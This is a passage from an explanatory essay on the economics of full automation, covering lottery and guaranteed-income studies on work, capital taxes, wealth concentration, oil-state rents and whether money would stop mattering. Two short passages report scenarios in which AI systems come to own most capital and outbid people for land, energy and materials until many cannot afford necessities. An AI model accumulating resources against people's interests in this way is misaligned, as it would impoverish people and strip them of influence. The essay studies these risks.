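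At that rate, a prize of $1 million after tax would reduce the share of winners in work by 37 percentage points. By the study's formula, the same prize would give a 50-year-old about $46,000 a year until the age of 80. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because Golosov and colleagues found that large prizes had less effect per dollar. Many people would therefore keep a job for at least a few years even if they had enough to live on, and many others would leave.

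Swedish lottery winners changed their work less. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, found that a prize of about $140,000 reduced the winner's total earnings over ten years by roughly half a year's income. Winners mostly worked shorter hours and stayed with the same employer.

*Inheritance and Labor Supply* (Brülhart, Eyquem and colleagues, 2026) tracked earnings before and after 135,150 inheritances and 5,340 lottery wins in the Swiss canton of Bern. Heirs of all ages earned less afterwards, but the effect was largest among those aged 55 to 64, mainly because of early retirement. Brülhart and colleagues estimate that inheritance reduces the total amount of work across society by only 0.5–1.9%, although it amounts to 10–15% of national income in rich countries. The reduction is small partly because most people inherit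 late in their working lives.

The OpenResearch trial tested regular payments, which are closer to Musk's cheques. Two non-profit organisations in Texas and Illinois gave 1,000 randomly chosen people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and gave a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 at enrolment. The larger payment raised recipients' household income by about 40%. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that recipients worked 1.3 hours a week less than the control group and that their employment rate was 4.1 percentage points lower. Recipients' partners cut their hours by a similar amount.

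Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. They didn't find better jobs or spend measurably more time on childcare, and there was no significant increase in degrees. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that people under 30 accounted for the reduction in work and that there was no significant effect among older recipients, though this comparison was exploratory.

| | Earnings given up for each extra dollar |
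|---|---|
| American lottery winners' households | About 50 cents |
| OpenResearch recipients' households | 28 cents |
| Swiss lottery winners | 15 cents |
| Swedish lottery winners | 11 cents |

The gap between countries partly reflects different methods, since the American figures cover the years soon after people receive the money, while the Swiss and Swedish figures are lifetime estimates. But Golosov and colleagues still found a larger response in the United States when they used comparable measures.

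The permanent dividends paid in Alaska and North Carolina have been too small to replace a wage. Alaska has paid every resident a yearly share of its oil wealth since 1982, and the 2019 payment was $1,606. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found no effect on overall employment but a rise of 1.8 percentage points in part-time work. Spending from the dividend may have created jobs, offsetting any drop in the number of people who wanted to work. In North Carolina, casino profits gave Eastern Cherokee families several thousand dollars per adult each year, and a study led by Randall Akee found that parents worked about as much as before.

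### Losing the income and losing the role

In 1931 and 1932 the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. People had far more free time but did less with it. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half, even though it had stopped charging for them, and many men could hardly say how they had spent the day. Jahoda later argued that a job provides daily structure, contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose, status and regular activity.

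The villagers had also lost most of their income, so the study can't show how much of the harm came from poverty. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) separated the effects of work and income by randomly assigning 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh to paid survey work, cash of equal value without work, or a control group. Work improved psychological wellbeing substantially more than cash did. Two thirds of those employed were willing to keep working for a while without pay. In a 2021 version of the study, Hussam and colleagues reported that cash alone brought no improvement and that the benefits of work were concentrated among men.

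This is strong evidence that work can matter apart from income, but the setting probably makes the effect larger. Bangladesh bars the refugees from formal employment and restricts their movement, so many of them have little else to do, while a Swiss lottery winner who stops working can travel or join a club.

In October 2020 the public employment service of Lower Austria began offering a job to everyone in the municipality around the old Marienthal factory who had been unemployed for more than nine months, with no penalty for refusing. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, found that participants' economic and psychological wellbeing improved, but their physical health did not. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that wellbeing, status and social inclusion rose even before people started work. The prospect of a wage might explain that early gain,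 but a daily schedule can't, so the programme is weaker evidence than the refugee experiment that having a job matters apart from the pay.

Whether people chose to stop working also seems important. People who received OpenResearch payments reported higher wellbeing than the control group in the first year and about the same afterwards, so working less did them no obvious harm. But only about 4% had left work because of the payments, so their wellbeing could have fallen without noticeably changing the average.

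In a 2014 study of German survey data, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed people became much more satisfied with life when they officially retired. They had no job before or after, and their daily lives changed little, so they were probably happier because society no longer expected them to work. Some of the harm of unemployment therefore comes from failing to meet an expectation that could fade if hardly anyone had a job.

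### If nobody else had to work

In almost all these cases, most other people still worked. A lottery winner who quits has free weekdays while friends are busy, and may have to explain the decision. If everyone had enough to live on, there would be more company during the day and less stigma, so more people might quit than the lottery studies suggest. The refugee camp and 1930s Marienthal are partial exceptions, since many people there had no work. But both communities were poor, and the people in them had not chosen to stop working.

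The OpenResearch payments were too small to live on and lasted only three years, so giving up a career for them would have been risky. Musk's universal high income would remove that risk if people trusted it to last. Keynes's failed forecast of a fifteen-hour week is weaker evidence than it seems that people would keep working. Incomes since 1930 have grown largely through higher wages, which also increased what people lost by taking time off, whereas people would receive income from machines whether they worked or not.

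The studies are therefore better evidence about the first few years of a generous payment than about a society that has lived on one for generations. They suggest that an immediate mass exit from work is unlikely while jobs remain available. They can't show whether children who grew up without expecting to need a job would want one, or whether clubs, families and voluntary work would give them enough of what their grandparents got from employment.

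## Where income would come from without wages

Even if nobody earned a wage, the owners of automated factories would still earn income from them. Whether everyone else could live on a share of that income depends on how large it is and whether governments can collect that share.

Suppose an economy of 100 people produces 100 a year, and half goes to wages and half to owners of capital. After full automation it produces 1,000, of which 5% goes to wages. Wages still total 50, but capital income rises to 950. A 10% tax on capital income raises 95, almost twice the total paid in wages. Sharing that equally would nearly triple the income of someone who had only a wage.

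The result is very different if growth is small. If automation raises output only to 120, again with a labour share of 5%, workers lose 44 of their 50 in wages, and the same tax raises 11.4.

| | Output of 1,000 | Output of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 50 | 6 |
| Capital income | 950 | 114 |
| Raised by a 10% tax on capital income | 95 | 11.4 |
| Raised if half of capital income escapes the tax | 47.5 | 5.7 |
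| Tax rate needed to make up for lost wages | None | 39% |
| Tax rate needed if half of capital income escapes | None | 77% |

With enough growth, even a tax that owners partly avoid raises a lot of money. Without that growth, the government would need a high tax rate and a way to stop owners from avoiding it.

### Retirement at 18

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make most people much better off even if wages collapse. They note that people already receive income from investments, rent and government transfers such as pensions. They calculate that if American output rose tenfold and tax revenue rose in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. They had a commercial interest in this forecast, since they wrote the essay for the website of Mechanize, a company that aims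 to automate work, and it ends with an advertisement for software engineers.

Paying $150,000 to each of about 270 million adults would cost $40 trillion, or 13–14% of an output of $300 trillion. That is a smaller share than rich countries already devote to public social spending, which is 15–35% of GDP by the essay's figures. If output only doubled, 13–14% of it would pay each adult about $30,000.

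Tax revenue is less certain to keep pace with output. Suppose a government takes 30% of wages and 15% of capital income. In the example above, when output rises tenfold, its revenue rises only sevenfold, from 22.5 to 157.5. When output rises only to 120, revenue falls to 18.9, because so much income has moved from wages to capital, which is taxed at half the rate. The government would then have to change its tax laws just to keep paying for existing schools and hospitals.

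Barnett and his co-authors compare future humans to the citizens of Qatar, who make up about 6% of the country's workforce. Migrants do most of the work, while citizens can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. The example shows that a group can live well on income it doesn't earn by working. But who qualifies matters, since most people who live in Qatar can't claim these benefits.

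### Who owns capital now

The essay also argues that even a small amount of capital would probably be enough for a comfortable retirement. Many people don't have even that. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% held no shares in 2022. In 2023, the richest 1% of households owned 54% of the publicly traded shares held by Americans, and the poorest half owned 1%.

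The next table applies that distribution to the 100-person economy, assuming everyone earns the same wage. The average income before automation is 1.

| Income per person | Before automation | Output of 1,000, no tax | Output of 1,000, 10% tax shared equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 27.5 | 514 | 463 |
| Next 9% | 2.7 | 42 | 39 |
| Next 40% | 0.58 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Poorest 50% | 0.51 | 0.69 | 1.6 |

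Output rises tenfold, but without the tax the poorer half's income grows by only about a third. With the tax, their income triples, though the richest person still has almost 300 times as much. If output rose only to 120, the poorer half would lose 84% of their income without a tax.

The table somewhat overstates inequality because shares are more concentrated than other capital, such as houses. Property makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans. But Trammell and Patel doubt that an ordinary house would gain much value from automation, because houses don't help make computers, robots or energy. The median American house costs as much as 400 acres of Montana pasture, so most of its value comes from the building and being near other people.

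Ownership is at least as unequal worldwide. The World Inequality Report 2022 estimated that the richest tenth of adults owned 76% of all wealth and the poorest half 2%.

### Why the gap could keep growing

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because when machines need workers, accumulating more machines lowers the return on each one and raises wages, which limits the owners' gains. They expect him to be right once machines no longer need workers, because that limit disappears.

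Suppose two families start with equal wealth, and one reinvests 80% of its income from capital while the other reinvests 40%. If capital earns 5% a year, the first family is 1.5 times as rich as the second after twenty years. If capital earns 30%, it is nearly eight times as rich. A family that has to spend all its investment income gets no richer while the others do, so a small shareholding would provide a comfortable living only if its owner could afford to reinvest most of the income.

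Returns may also differ between investors, because some of the fastest-growing companies stay private and usually only large investors can buy into them. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel suggest that even if everyone saved the same fraction and earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95. The coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it. The highest on record for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

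Their main remedy is a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries. They also favour heavy taxes on large inheritances. About half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing inheritances should discourage saving less than taxing the living does.

### Would a tax on capital hurt workers?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that the labour share approaches zero only if capital keeps growing without limit or machines can perfectly replace people. Capital can grow without limit only if the return on new capital always exceeds the return savers demand, perhaps 3–5% a year, plus depreciation. AI hardware might lose 30% of its value each year because rapid progress quickly makes machines obsolete.

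This is a good reason to doubt that labour's share will reach zero, but the case for sharing capital income doesn't depend on it reaching zero, and in the examples above it is 5%. Obsolescence also matters less for an automated economy, because most of its capital is factories, power stations and other equipment that ages more slowly than chips. Binder's maximum growth rate of 0.59 a year, which already allows for wear, is far above the return that savers demand. Land or energy shortages could eventually bring returns down, but the owners of land and energy would then receive more of the income.

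Albrecht also objects that workers would end up paying the tax. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they invest less until the return before tax has risen enough to compensate them. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, so their wages fall. Even if countries agreed on a worldwide tax, people could still respond by saving less.

How much this matters depends on how large wages still are. Suppose a 10% tax on capital income reduces output by 10%, and the government gives all the revenue to workers.

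| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Output without the tax | 100 | 1,000 |
| Output with the tax | 90 | 900 |
| Wages with the tax | 45 | 45 |
| Revenue | 4.5 | 85.5 |
| Workers' total income, up or down from 50 | 49.5 | 130.5 |

The same tax makes workers slightly poorer today and much richer after full automation. Albrecht is therefore right to warn against introducing it too early, but the objection weakens as wages shrink.

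When growth comes from reinvestment, taxing investors also slows it, as Trammell and Patel acknowledge, and the loss builds up over time. If a tax lowered growth from 32% a year to 28.8%, output after twenty years would be about half what it would have been without the tax. People without capital would still be better off with a tenth of the smaller economy than with almost none of the larger one. A very high tax, however, could leave them worse off in the long run.

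People might not even own the capital. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay, who co-wrote a paper on how people might lose influence to AI, expects AI systems to end up owning most of it. Redistributing income between rich and poor people would then leave most income untouched.

### Which taxes owners could avoid

A basic income distributes money, so it still needs a source of funding. The main options differ in who pays and how easily they can avoid paying.

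| Source | Who pays | How they could avoid it | Tried or proposed by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on profits | Shareholders, and workers if firms invest less | Report profits or build factories elsewhere | Most countries |
| Yearly tax on wealth | People with large fortunes | Emigrate or undervalue assets | Norway, Spain, Switzerland |
| Tax on land value | Landowners | Very little | Denmark, Estonia |
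| Tax on consumption | Anyone who spends | Reinvest, or spend abroad | Most countries |
| Tax on AI use | AI companies and their customers | Run the models abroad | Proposed |
| Public shareholdings | Taxpayers, or shareholders who give up part of their stake | Move the company abroad | Funds in Alaska and Norway |

Companies can avoid a profits tax without moving their machines. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) mentions that they can transfer patents and other intangible property to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, so that the profits appear there. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinationals. In 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American companies from its main provisions. Countries can therefore coordinate, but their coordination is weakest for American companies, where it would matter most because many of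 the leading AI companies are American.

Full automation would also make it easier to move the machines. Robot factories wouldn't need to be near skilled workers, and fast growth would let investors relocate by building elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one of them raises its tax. If the capital grows at 5% a year and all new investment goes to the other country, after about eight years that country has twice as much capital as the one that raised its tax. At 32% a year, it takes about 15 months.

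Land can't move, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. But a land tax can't raise more than the land earns. Trammell and Patel put natural resources at about 5% of income, or much more if urban land counts. At 5%, taxing all of this income would raise 50 in the economy that produces 1,000, as much as all wages, but only 6 in the economy that produces 120. A land tax is still a good place to start, and it would raise more if land grew scarce.

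Trammell and Patel accept that a flat tax on consumption, paid back equally to everyone, wouldn't discourage saving, because the rate is the same whenever people spend. But the tax raises less when owners reinvest more. With an output of 1,000, a 20% tax on consumption raises 100 if owners reinvest half of the output, but only 20 if they reinvest 90%. Such a tax can pay for a decent basic income, but it does little to limit the power of someone who owns a thousand factories and spends modestly.

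Some proposals would also tax AI directly, for example through a charge on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, doubt that taxing only software would work for long. They expect AI software to become so plentiful that production is limited by computers and robots, and almost all income goes to the owners of this hardware. They conclude that lasting redistribution has to reach that income, through taxes or shared ownership.

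Any tax on capital also has a timing problem. *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History* (Hemel 2024) explains that the best tax is zero before people have decided how much to save and 100% afterwards, when it can no longer affect their decision. A government that seized the robots once would discourage investors from building more unless they believed it would never do so again. A moderate, predictable tax is probably safer.

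### Basic income or basic capital

In an economy that doubles every 26 months, a basic income that starts at a quarter of average income and rises only with prices would be worth 1% of average income after ten years. Recipients would be no poorer than at the start, but they would have missed almost all the growth. Growiec and colleagues therefore favour linking the payment to capital income. A payment set at a fixed percentage of capital income would rise with it automatically, but would also fall in a slump.

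The alternative is to give people capital, a policy some economists call universal basic capital. Under a 2025 law, the American government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 5% a year, this grows to about $2,400 by the time the child is 18, far too little to live on. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a larger proposal in 2021. Each year, big companies would give a national fund shares worth 2.5% of their value, landowners would pay it 2.5% of the value of their land, and the fund would pay every adult.

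If people can sell their capital, some soon will. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many sold them cheaply to buyers who built up large stakes. After full automation, people who sold their capital might never recover, because they couldn't earn the money back by working. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how fast people can spend their capital. A public fund that nobody can sell individually avoids this problem, but it makes people depend on whoever controls it.

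*From Oil Wells to Citizens' Wealth* (Kaznacheev, 2026) describes how Alaska puts at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into a fund that invests around the world. The state constitution forbids politicians to spend the principal. The fund has grown from $734,000 in 1977 to more than $80 billion, or roughly $108,000 for each resident.

Since 2018 Alaska has withdrawn about 5% of its Permanent Fund's value each year, and the legislature decides how to split the money between residents and the government. The withdrawal is about $5,400 per resident, but the 2025 dividend was about $1,000. Alaskans still benefit from the rest because it helps fund the government and they pay no state income tax, but they have much less control over it than a shareholder has over a dividend.

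The Alaskan fund is also far too small to replace wages. Paying everyone $30,000 a year by withdrawing 5% of a fund annually would require $600,000 per person. Even Norway's oil fund, one of the largest in the world, holds only a little over $300,000 per Norwegian. If automation raised returns to 20%, $150,000 per person would be enough, but a fund that paid out everything it earned would shrink relative to the growing economy.

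A government could instead own data centres and give each citizen a share of the computing capacity to use or rent out. But chips are a poor long-term asset. If they lose 30% of their value each year, they are worth only about a sixth of their original price after five years, so the government would have to keep replacing them. A fund with shares in many industries would be safer, and it would also earn money if most of the profits went to power companies or robot makers.

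### Countries that own little

All these schemes are easier for a country with plenty of capital to tax. Poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones over the past 75 years, largely because imported machines and know-how made their workers much more productive. Trammell and Patel expect poor countries to lose this advantage when machines no longer need workers. A country with energy or minerals might still attract investment, but foreigners often own those too. They own about half of South Africa's natural resources, for example.

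A universal income within the United States would do little for a garment worker in Bangladesh whose factory had closed. A poor country could tax its foreign-owned factories, but their owners could build the next ones somewhere else, so the country might have to rely on transfers from abroad. Rich countries now give about 0.3% of their national income in aid. If their combined output rose tenfold, from roughly $65 trillion, the same percentage would come to about $2 trillion a year, or $500 each for four billion people. That would help the poorest a great deal, but it wouldn't replace a wage in most countries.

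### Would governments still look after people they didn't need?

Even a rich government may choose not to share its wealth. Binder argues that governments have been accountable to citizens partly because they needed people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers. Rulers who live on oil money can often ignore their people, and he warns that full automation could put every government in the same position.

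Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that a government funded by taxes on workers has a financial reason to build good schools, since educated people earn more and pay more tax, while a government funded by taxes on AI companies does not. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Company taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

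People could lose influence without becoming poor. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which people live comfortably on transfers while AI systems make most economic decisions. It also describes a worse one, in which AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials until many people can't afford necessities. A basic income would prevent the worse outcome only if the government kept raising it as necessities became more expensive, and people with no influence would have trouble making the government do that.

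Barnett and his co-authors are more hopeful because democracies already redistribute on a huge scale, although the rich would presumably prefer them not to. For example, rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, partly because pensioners vote, even though few of them work or could serve as soldiers. This is strong evidence that people don't have to be productive to receive support. It is weaker evidence that the vote alone would secure that support, because pensioners live among workers who expect to retire and whose cooperation the government still needs.

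Trammell and Patel add that redistribution could become easier while democracy lasts, because high taxes would no longer discourage hard work and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. They also suggest that people could keep some power through their ability to cause destruction, even if they weren't needed for production. The commenter who expects AI systems to own most capital replies, convincingly, that such a threat would give a government a reason to fear its population and want a smaller one.

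### What oil states do with their money

Oil states are the closest existing test, and their people have fared very differently. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor around 1970, each was then ruled by one autocrat for decades, and each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money.

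Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats rulers faced. In the 1960s and 1970s, Oman's rulers faced an organised movement that wanted to overthrow them, and they used health care and schools to win over its potential supporters. Among oil states more widely, those that faced such movements had secondary-school enrolment 15 percentage points higher than those that didn't over the following fifteen years. Separatist revolts had no similar effect, probably because better schools don't satisfy people who want their own country.

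If Oman's rulers shared the oil money because they feared a revolt, a future ruler with loyal drones and constant surveillance would have less reason to share. Drago and Laine make this point and add that rulers who have bought off a revolt can always return to repression.

Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, give rulers a reason to be generous as long as revolt remains possible. In their analysis, handing over a large share of oil wealth prevents violence, but a small share can provoke it. Direct payments to people prevent it most effectively. A government that fears revolt could therefore be worse off paying a token basic income than a large one.

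Norway shares its oil wealth without any threat of revolt. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, and research that Drago and Laine cite suggests this mattered. Most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already strongly democratic generally avoided this. Political scientists still disagree about how common the resource curse is, and some careful studies find no curse.

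Alaska, too, had elections and courts before its oil boom. Kaznacheev reports that politicians there consider it dangerous to attack the dividend, because every resident would notice the loss. But neither case shows what happens when a government no longer needs its people. Norway still gets most of its revenue from other sources, Alaska is part of a larger democracy, and both need human workers, police and soldiers.

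The evidence from oil is therefore more encouraging for today's democracies than for dictatorships, and it favours acting early. *Position* (2026) argues that governments should introduce a tax on tokens before they lose their reason to serve citizens. Such a tax can later be repealed, but a constitutionally protected public fund that already pays people a dividend would be harder to abolish, especially if voters had come to rely on the dividend while their work still gave them bargaining power.

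## Whether money and prices would still matter

If goods became plentiful enough, people could have what they wanted without any income, so nobody would need to share out the income from machines. Musk returned to this idea throughout 2026. In June he said that money would at some point "stop being relevant" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money*). In July he told The Economist that money wouldn't matter in 2036 (*The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, 2026). On 29 October he wrote on X that saving for the distant future was "pointless" (Landymore, 2026, *Elon Musk, Who is Hoarding Nearly a Trillion Dollars, Says Saving Money*).

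In the July interview, he argues that people want money for goods and services such as food, housing, transport and entertainment, so they will have no reason to want it if machines provide more of these than anyone could consume. He accepts that they will need money until then.

Money would stop mattering if machines could supply everything people spend it on, and if whoever controlled the machines gave the output away. The investor Vinod Khosla questioned the second condition, saying that money would stop mattering only "if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). The first condition is doubtful even if the politics goes well.

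### Cheap and free

A person with no income can't buy bread even at one cent a loaf. Falling prices help people in proportion to what they have to spend, so people would still need some income even if goods were very cheap.

Goods sometimes become free in practice, usually because collecting payment would cost more than it brought in. A café gives away glasses of tap water for this reason. A farmer often has to pay for the same water, because irrigating a field uses enough to leave less for others. Full automation could make many more goods free in small amounts, but people who wanted very large amounts would probably still have to pay.

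The economist Anton Korinek considers "post-scarcity" a misnomer, because economists call anything scarce if its price is above zero. He prefers "material abundance". Many people in rich countries still worry about the rent, even though their income is twenty times what people had in 1800, who might have thought that such an income would end scarcity.

Musk also predicts deflation, a general fall in prices, because output will grow faster than the money supply. That would happen if money kept changing hands at the same pace. For example, if output rose elevenfold and the money supply fivefold, prices would fall by about 55%. But each dollar would then buy more than twice as much as before, so deflation alone would not make money irrelevant. The general price level is also an average, so it could fall while a house by the sea became far more expensive.

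### Choosing between uses

Suppose a region's power stations produce 100 units of electricity, but its hospitals, greenhouses, data centres and castle builders would use 150 if it were free. Robots can build more power stations, but this takes time, as well as steel and land that others want. Until they finish, some users have to go without. If electricity has a price, the users who care least about their last few units give them up; a castle builder, for example, might settle for a smaller castle.

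A government could use rations, queues or an AI planner instead. The planner would still need to know how many greenhouses the region gives up for each castle. Binder's growth calculations in *The AI industrial explosion part 3* show how such trade-offs remain without a market. To find the most efficient production methods, the computer calculates "shadow prices", which measure how much one more unit of each input would add. A society might manage without money, but it would still need something like these numbers. If the government handed out rations that people could trade, people would use them as money.

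Musk describes the same problem in AI, where more production would relieve one shortage and expose another. He told The Economist that electricity and cooling limit AI outside China, while chips limit it inside China. He expects data centres in space to solve the electricity problem, after which chips will be the limit everywhere.

Land is harder to expand. Earth has about 1.8 hectares of it per person, including Antarctica and the Sahara. If everyone asked the robots for a castle with two hectares of grounds, there wouldn't be enough land, however many robots there were.

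### When there might be enough

Binder considers a tenfold rise in output the minimum for giving everyone a wealthy American's living standard, which takes about 3.3 doublings. He calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, so the rise would take five and a half years. At the slower rate of one doubling every 26 months, it would take seven years.

Building the first machinery and power stations adds about four years. The total at the faster rate is then nine and a half years, or about eight if we count this construction as the first doubling. To be ready by 2036, the world would need full automation by 2028.

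Even this is optimistic, because an economy that reinvests half its output can consume only the other half. If the world now consumes about four fifths of its output, as Americans do, consuming ten times as much while reinvesting half would require 16 times today's output.

| Goal | Growth in output | Doublings | Time at 20 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times today's output | 10 times | 3.3 | 5.5 years |
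| Ten times today's consumption, with half of output reinvested | 16 times | 4 | 6.7 years |
| Ten times the world's output, all made by a country that now makes a sixth of it | 60 times | 5.9 | 9.8 years |

The economy could reach the second goal sooner by switching its factories to consumer goods towards the end. A country in an arms race would be reluctant to do this, so its households would wait longer for the benefits.

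The last row shows how much depends on where the factories are. Binder's growth rates are for America and similar economies, but his tenfold figure is for the whole world. To reach it, either most countries would have to automate or a few would have to supply the others.

The calculation also assumes that people share the output equally. If everyone's share stayed as it is now, a person living on $3 a day would live on the equivalent of $30 a day after a tenfold increase. That would be a huge improvement but still below the official American poverty line for someone living alone. Reaching the goal wouldn't make money irrelevant either, since wealthy Americans still use it and many of them want more.

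### Higher prices first

The build-out could make physical goods more expensive before they became cheap, as Binder expects. Suppose factories make 100 electric motors a day, 80 for washing machines and other household goods and 20 for robots. If a robot can pay for itself in six weeks, robot makers will offer far more than the usual price for the other 80 motors. Households then have to pay more for a new washing machine or keep their old one.

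His model in *The AI industrial explosion part 2* gives a similar result. Several industries now sell everything they can spare to consumers, so they can't supply households with more and build new factories at the same time. When he required consumption to rise steadily, he had to delay the start by a year to give industry time to expand. The model has no market prices, but in a real economy the shortage would raise them.

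### What machines can't make more of

In the 1930 essay that predicted a fifteen-hour week, Keynes divided human needs into two kinds. People feel absolute needs, such as the need for food, whatever their neighbours have. They feel relative needs only because meeting those needs lifts them above others. Keynes thought the economy might soon satisfy absolute needs, but relative needs might have no limit.

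The economist Fred Hirsch developed a similar idea in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He used the term "positional goods" for things whose value to one person depends on how many others have them. A spectator can see better by standing on tiptoe, but not if everyone else does it too. The idea covers more than envy, since a person might want an empty beach just because it is quiet, and it still stops being empty when everyone can afford to go.

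Some positional goods would matter less after full automation. One of Hirsch's examples was education, because people earn degrees to get ahead of other applicants for the same jobs. That competition would lose most of its purpose if there were few jobs. Land in city centres might also become cheaper if nobody had to commute, and faster transport would bring more places within an hour of the sea.

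Some things would still be scarce. Robots could copy a Vermeer perfectly, but a collector who wants the original wouldn't accept the copy. Human attention would also be limited, because an audience of a thousand people for one hour takes a thousand hours of human time. AI companions could listen too, but they wouldn't satisfy someone who wants a human audience. The same limit applies to any service that people insist on getting from other people.

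Control of a company is also scarce, and more output wouldn't change that, because only one shareholder can hold a majority of the votes. Musk told The Economist that his fortune mainly gives him control over the direction of his companies.

People can allocate scarce things without money. Universities can admit students by exam, and parks can assign camping permits by lottery. But people who care more than others about a scarce thing have a reason to trade for it. The Culture novels of Iain M. Banks, Musk's favourite picture of the future, describe a society without money. In one of them, *Look to Windward*, so many people want tickets to a concert that they start trading favours for them, in effect reinventing money.

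### Why plenty could make scarce things more expensive

Musk assumes that people will eventually have all the machine-made goods they want. If so, they will have money left over to bid for things in fixed supply. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy with one good that machines make ever more cheaply and another in fixed supply. In this model, the price of the fixed good rises if and only if total spending on the machine-made good falls.

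Suppose every household has 100 to spend, and spends 30 on machine-made goods and 70 on a home in a good location. The price of machine-made goods then falls by 90%.

| Machine-made goods bought | Spent on them | Left to bid for locations |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before the price fell, at the old price | 30 | 70 |
| 5 times as many | 15 | 85 |
| 10 times as many | 30 | 70 |
| 20 times as many | 60 | 40 |

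If people soon have enough machine-made goods, as in the second row, good locations become more expensive. They become cheaper only if people want so many more of these goods that they spend more on them in total, which means they don't have enough yet. The model doesn't establish which case is more likely. Trammell argues that AI would keep inventing things to buy, which fits the last row. Computers are closer to the second row, since they take a smaller share of American business income than they did in the late 1990s. Neither case supports the claim that money would stop mattering.

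In the model, a person's share of a good in fixed supply, such as land, is a weighted average of their share of purchasing power and their share of the good's ownership. Suppose the two count equally in a society of 100 people. Someone with 1% of the purchasing power but no land would then get 0.5% of the land. Equal cheques would therefore not give everyone equal access if ownership were unequal.

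### Whether saving is pointless

Musk's advice is partly right about cash. If the government issued money as fast as output grew, average prices would stay the same, and $10,000 kept in a drawer would still buy the same goods in ten years. But if incomes rose tenfold and land prices rose with them, the cash would buy only a tenth as much land.

Saving in shares is different, because the same assumptions that make goods plentiful also make capital very productive. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* predicts that interest rates will rise sharply once machines can reproduce quickly. At 30% a year, $10,000 becomes about $138,000 after ten years, compared with $16,000 at 5%.

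There is still a reasonable argument for spending the money now, because people who expect to be much richer later have less use for savings. Suppose a worker is certain that a universal high income will make them ten times richer in ten years. Economists' average estimate of how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer is an η of 1.35, the figure in Binder's discussion of saving. At that rate, a dollar will be worth about 1/22 as much to the worker in ten years as it is today. Their savings would grow only fourteenfold, which doesn't make up for that fall in value, so they should spend the money now.

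But the argument depends on being nearly certain. If there is a 10% chance that the worker's income stays the same, a dollar saved is worth almost twice as much as a dollar spent. Saving would still be worth more than spending, though by a smaller margin, if there were also a 20% chance that AI killed everyone first, the top of the range that Musk gave in 2025, according to his interviewer. Savings would be even more valuable if the worker lost their wage and received nothing in its place. As Pavithran (2026) points out in *Elon Musk's bold AI prediction*, Musk's own advice in January was conditional on his forecasts coming true.

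Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, warn that people who lose their jobs during the transition and have little savings might not be able to support themselves afterwards. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that differences in wealth could become permanent. If AI did all the work and gave everyone equally good investment advice, everyone's capital would grow at the same rate, and nobody could catch up by working or starting a business. Trammell and Patel expect returns to differ, which would widen the gaps. In either case, people who start with nothing would do badly unless others shared with them.

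Wealth might also determine who can use the machines. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that households receive AI labour according to their wealth when advanced AI arrives. In the simplest case, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more AI labour. If wealth counts more heavily, it might get 21% more. The assumption is plausible as long as owners rent computers to the highest bidder. Allocation by wealth would give people a reason to save more as AGI approaches. Part of this saving would be a contest of the kind Hirsch described, since nobody gains a larger share if everyone doubles their savings.

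### Which uses of income could fade

Most household spending buys a mixture of things that machines could make and things they couldn't.

| Spending on | What could become nearly free | What would still be scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Everyday meals | A table at a famous chef's restaurant |
| Housing | The building, furniture and repairs | The site |
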